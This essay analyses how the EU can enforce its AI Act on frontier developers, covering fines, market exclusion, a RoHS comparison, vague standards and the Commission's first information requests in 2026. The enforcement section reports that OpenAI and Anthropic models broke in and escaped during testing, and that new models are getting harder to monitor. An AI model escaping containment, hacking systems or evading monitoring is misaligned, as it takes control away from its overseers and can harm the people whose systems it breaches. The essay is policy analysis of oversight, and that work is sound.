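But the Commission would probably remove one model, not everything a developer sells. In the example the new model adds 10% to revenue, so withdrawing it from the EU would cost only $20 million a week if customers went back to the old one. That loss would take a year and a half to match the maximum fine. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to a rival's newer model instead, as many might when several developers offer similar ones.

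In the two-company example, a company that defects alone earns 14 and loses 2 through its own unsafe system, which leaves 12, compared with 7 if both companies are careful. If regulators always catch the defector and permanently exclude it from an EU market that provides a fifth of its revenue, it still gets 14 × 0.8 − 2 = 9.2, which is more than 7. The EU would have to provide about 36% of its revenue to make defecting no better than mutual care. If precautions cost 0.5 instead of 3, however, each company gets 9.5 when both are careful, and losing a fifth of revenue is enough to deter defection. The threat of losing the EU market may therefore work only for precautions that are fairly cheap.

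Exclusion from the EU market protects careful companies only inside the EU. A careless rival could still take their customers in America and Asia, and keep using the excluded model internally to develop the next one. Some companies may release a model late in the EU, or not at all, rather than change it. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld from the EU a model that could process images because it found the rules unpredictable.

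### Where market access worked, and where it leaked

The EU's RoHS directive, which limits hazardous substances in electronics, shows how the threat of exclusion works over many years. Since July 2006, it has generally barred companies from selling electronics in the EU if any single material in them, such as a solder joint, contains more than 0.1% lead or 0.01% cadmium by weight. The manufacturer declares that its product complies, without advance approval from any authority, and keeps documents to support this. It risks losing the right to sell the product if an inspector finds otherwise.

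Large manufacturers had already seen how expensive it could be to have products kept off the market. Just before Christmas 2001, the Netherlands held back about 1.3 million of Sony's PlayStation consoles because their cables contained more cadmium than Dutch law allowed. When the EU's RoHS directive took effect, many large companies switched to lead-free solder worldwide, because separate production lines for Europe would have been costly and easy to mix up.

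Cheaper products comply much less often. The European Chemicals Agency reported in 2023 that national inspectors had checked more than 2,400 consumer products and found that 18% broke EU rules on chemicals. The figure was 52% for electrical devices such as chargers, cables, headphones and electric toys. The usual causes were lead in solder, cadmium in circuit boards, and phthalates, plastic softeners that RoHS has restricted since 2019. Inspectors often choose products they suspect, so the share across the whole market is probably lower. Still, careless manufacturers evidently sell many illegal products in the EU, so RoHS protects careful ones less than OpenAI's 2019 post suggested.

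A small importer of chargers risks one shipment and can start again under another name, while Sony would lose a famous brand's sales across a continent. Developers of the most capable AI models are like Sony, because there are few of them and regulators know who they are. Open-weight models are an exception, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded even if a withdrawal order stopped the developer from distributing the model.

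RoHS also has a great advantage over the AI Act because any competent laboratory can measure how much lead a solder joint contains.

### Are the standards precise enough?

Articles 53 and 55 set out what a developer must achieve but give little detail on how. The EU fills in the details with a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can sign the Code and follow it to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

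*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it.

Parts of the Code are precise. For example, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two. The Code's central safety rule is much less precise. A developer should go ahead with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for this. It must justify these criteria to the AI Office, which gives the Commission more influence over a developer's safety framework than California has. Even so, two developers could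 follow the Code with quite different levels of care.

Formal standards don't yet settle what counts as compliance. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has officially published a reference to one, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for the AI Act's standards, missed their original 2025 deadline. The requested standards also cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, partly because the standards were not ready.

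Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. An auditor checks that the company has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard does not specify which tests a frontier model must pass, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model without violating it. It is also not a harmonised standard, so a certificate does not establish compliance with the Act.

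| Rule | Would a violation be clear? |
|---|---|
| RoHS: no more than 0.1% lead in any material | Yes, a laboratory can measure it |
| Article 53: publish a summary of training data | Usually, because anyone can see that the summary is missing |
| Code of Practice: report incidents within fixed deadlines | Yes, once someone knows of the incident and agrees that it is serious |
| Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks | Only in extreme cases, such as no assessment at all |
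| Code of Practice: proceed only if risks are acceptable | Rarely, since the developer proposes the criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001: maintain a system for managing AI | Yes for missing procedures, but not for inadequate safety tests |

The clearest rules thus mostly concern documents and deadlines, while the rules that require expensive precautions are open to dispute. A developer deciding whether to delay a release would have a reasonable chance of defending a thin risk assessment, which lowers the expected penalty well below 11 days of revenue.

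The Act already places duties on the developer of the underlying model, so it should be less likely to backfire than the specialist-only rules that Laufer and colleagues modelled. Its rules for high-risk systems, which affect many specialists, take effect later.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had confirmed by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from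 EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. The 29th may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen made that weekend, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

One of the two sets of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This fits the table above, since the Commission could see which summaries were missing without investigating.

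The other set went to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how they prevented people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

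OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

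In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

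No order or fine had followed by 4 December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

If the Commission does open proceedings, the companies have a serious defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think this exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. Bloomberg's sources suggest the opposing argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it explicitly mentions risks from a model's development. The exemption may also be weaker if the model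 was already on sale when the company tested it. If the companies' reading prevailed, the Act would do little about unreleased models inside a developer's own data centre. Private gatekeepers cannot reach those models either.

### Early penalties or more dialogue

Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. A later open letter from three other organisations, which Uuk describes, asks the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also asks the EU to verify developers'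 claims, since the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves.

In the study of American paper mills, a single fine also improved behaviour at other mills, which supports the case for an early fine. Until the Commission fines someone, developers can only guess how serious it is about enforcement, as Volkswagen's managers had to.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. When the rules are vague, a developer can use these discussions to learn what the AI Office expects before making an expensive mistake. This approach may also encourage openness, because companies might report fewer incidents if the first to report one received the first large fines.

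The AI Office's small staff is another reason to favour dialogue. Soares reports that the office had 145 employees in July, 34 of them working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more employees. A legal dispute with a large company could occupy much of such a team for years, and if the Commission lost its first case over the research exemption, companies would take its later threats less seriously.

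The Commission could get many of the advantages of both approaches by starting with rules whose violations are easy to prove. Fines for missing documents or late incident reports would show that the Commission was willing to punish companies, without asking a court to decide how much testing is enough or punishing companies that report promptly. But these fines would mainly deter violations that save developers little money, and a developer could keep perfect records while rushing its safety tests.

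Pressure from the US government makes any penalty less likely. After the Commission announced its fine on Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading developers are American, so almost any large fine or withdrawal under the AI Act risks a trade dispute whose costs would fall on European exporters outside the AI industry. If developers think there is only a one-in-four chance that the Commission would accept that risk, the expected penalty is less than three days of revenue, even for a violation the Commission is certain to discover.

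The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, cautioned that it would take time. If the United States adopted rules similar to the EU's, it would have less reason to retaliate when the EU enforced its own, and a careless developer would also risk losing access to the United States, its largest market.
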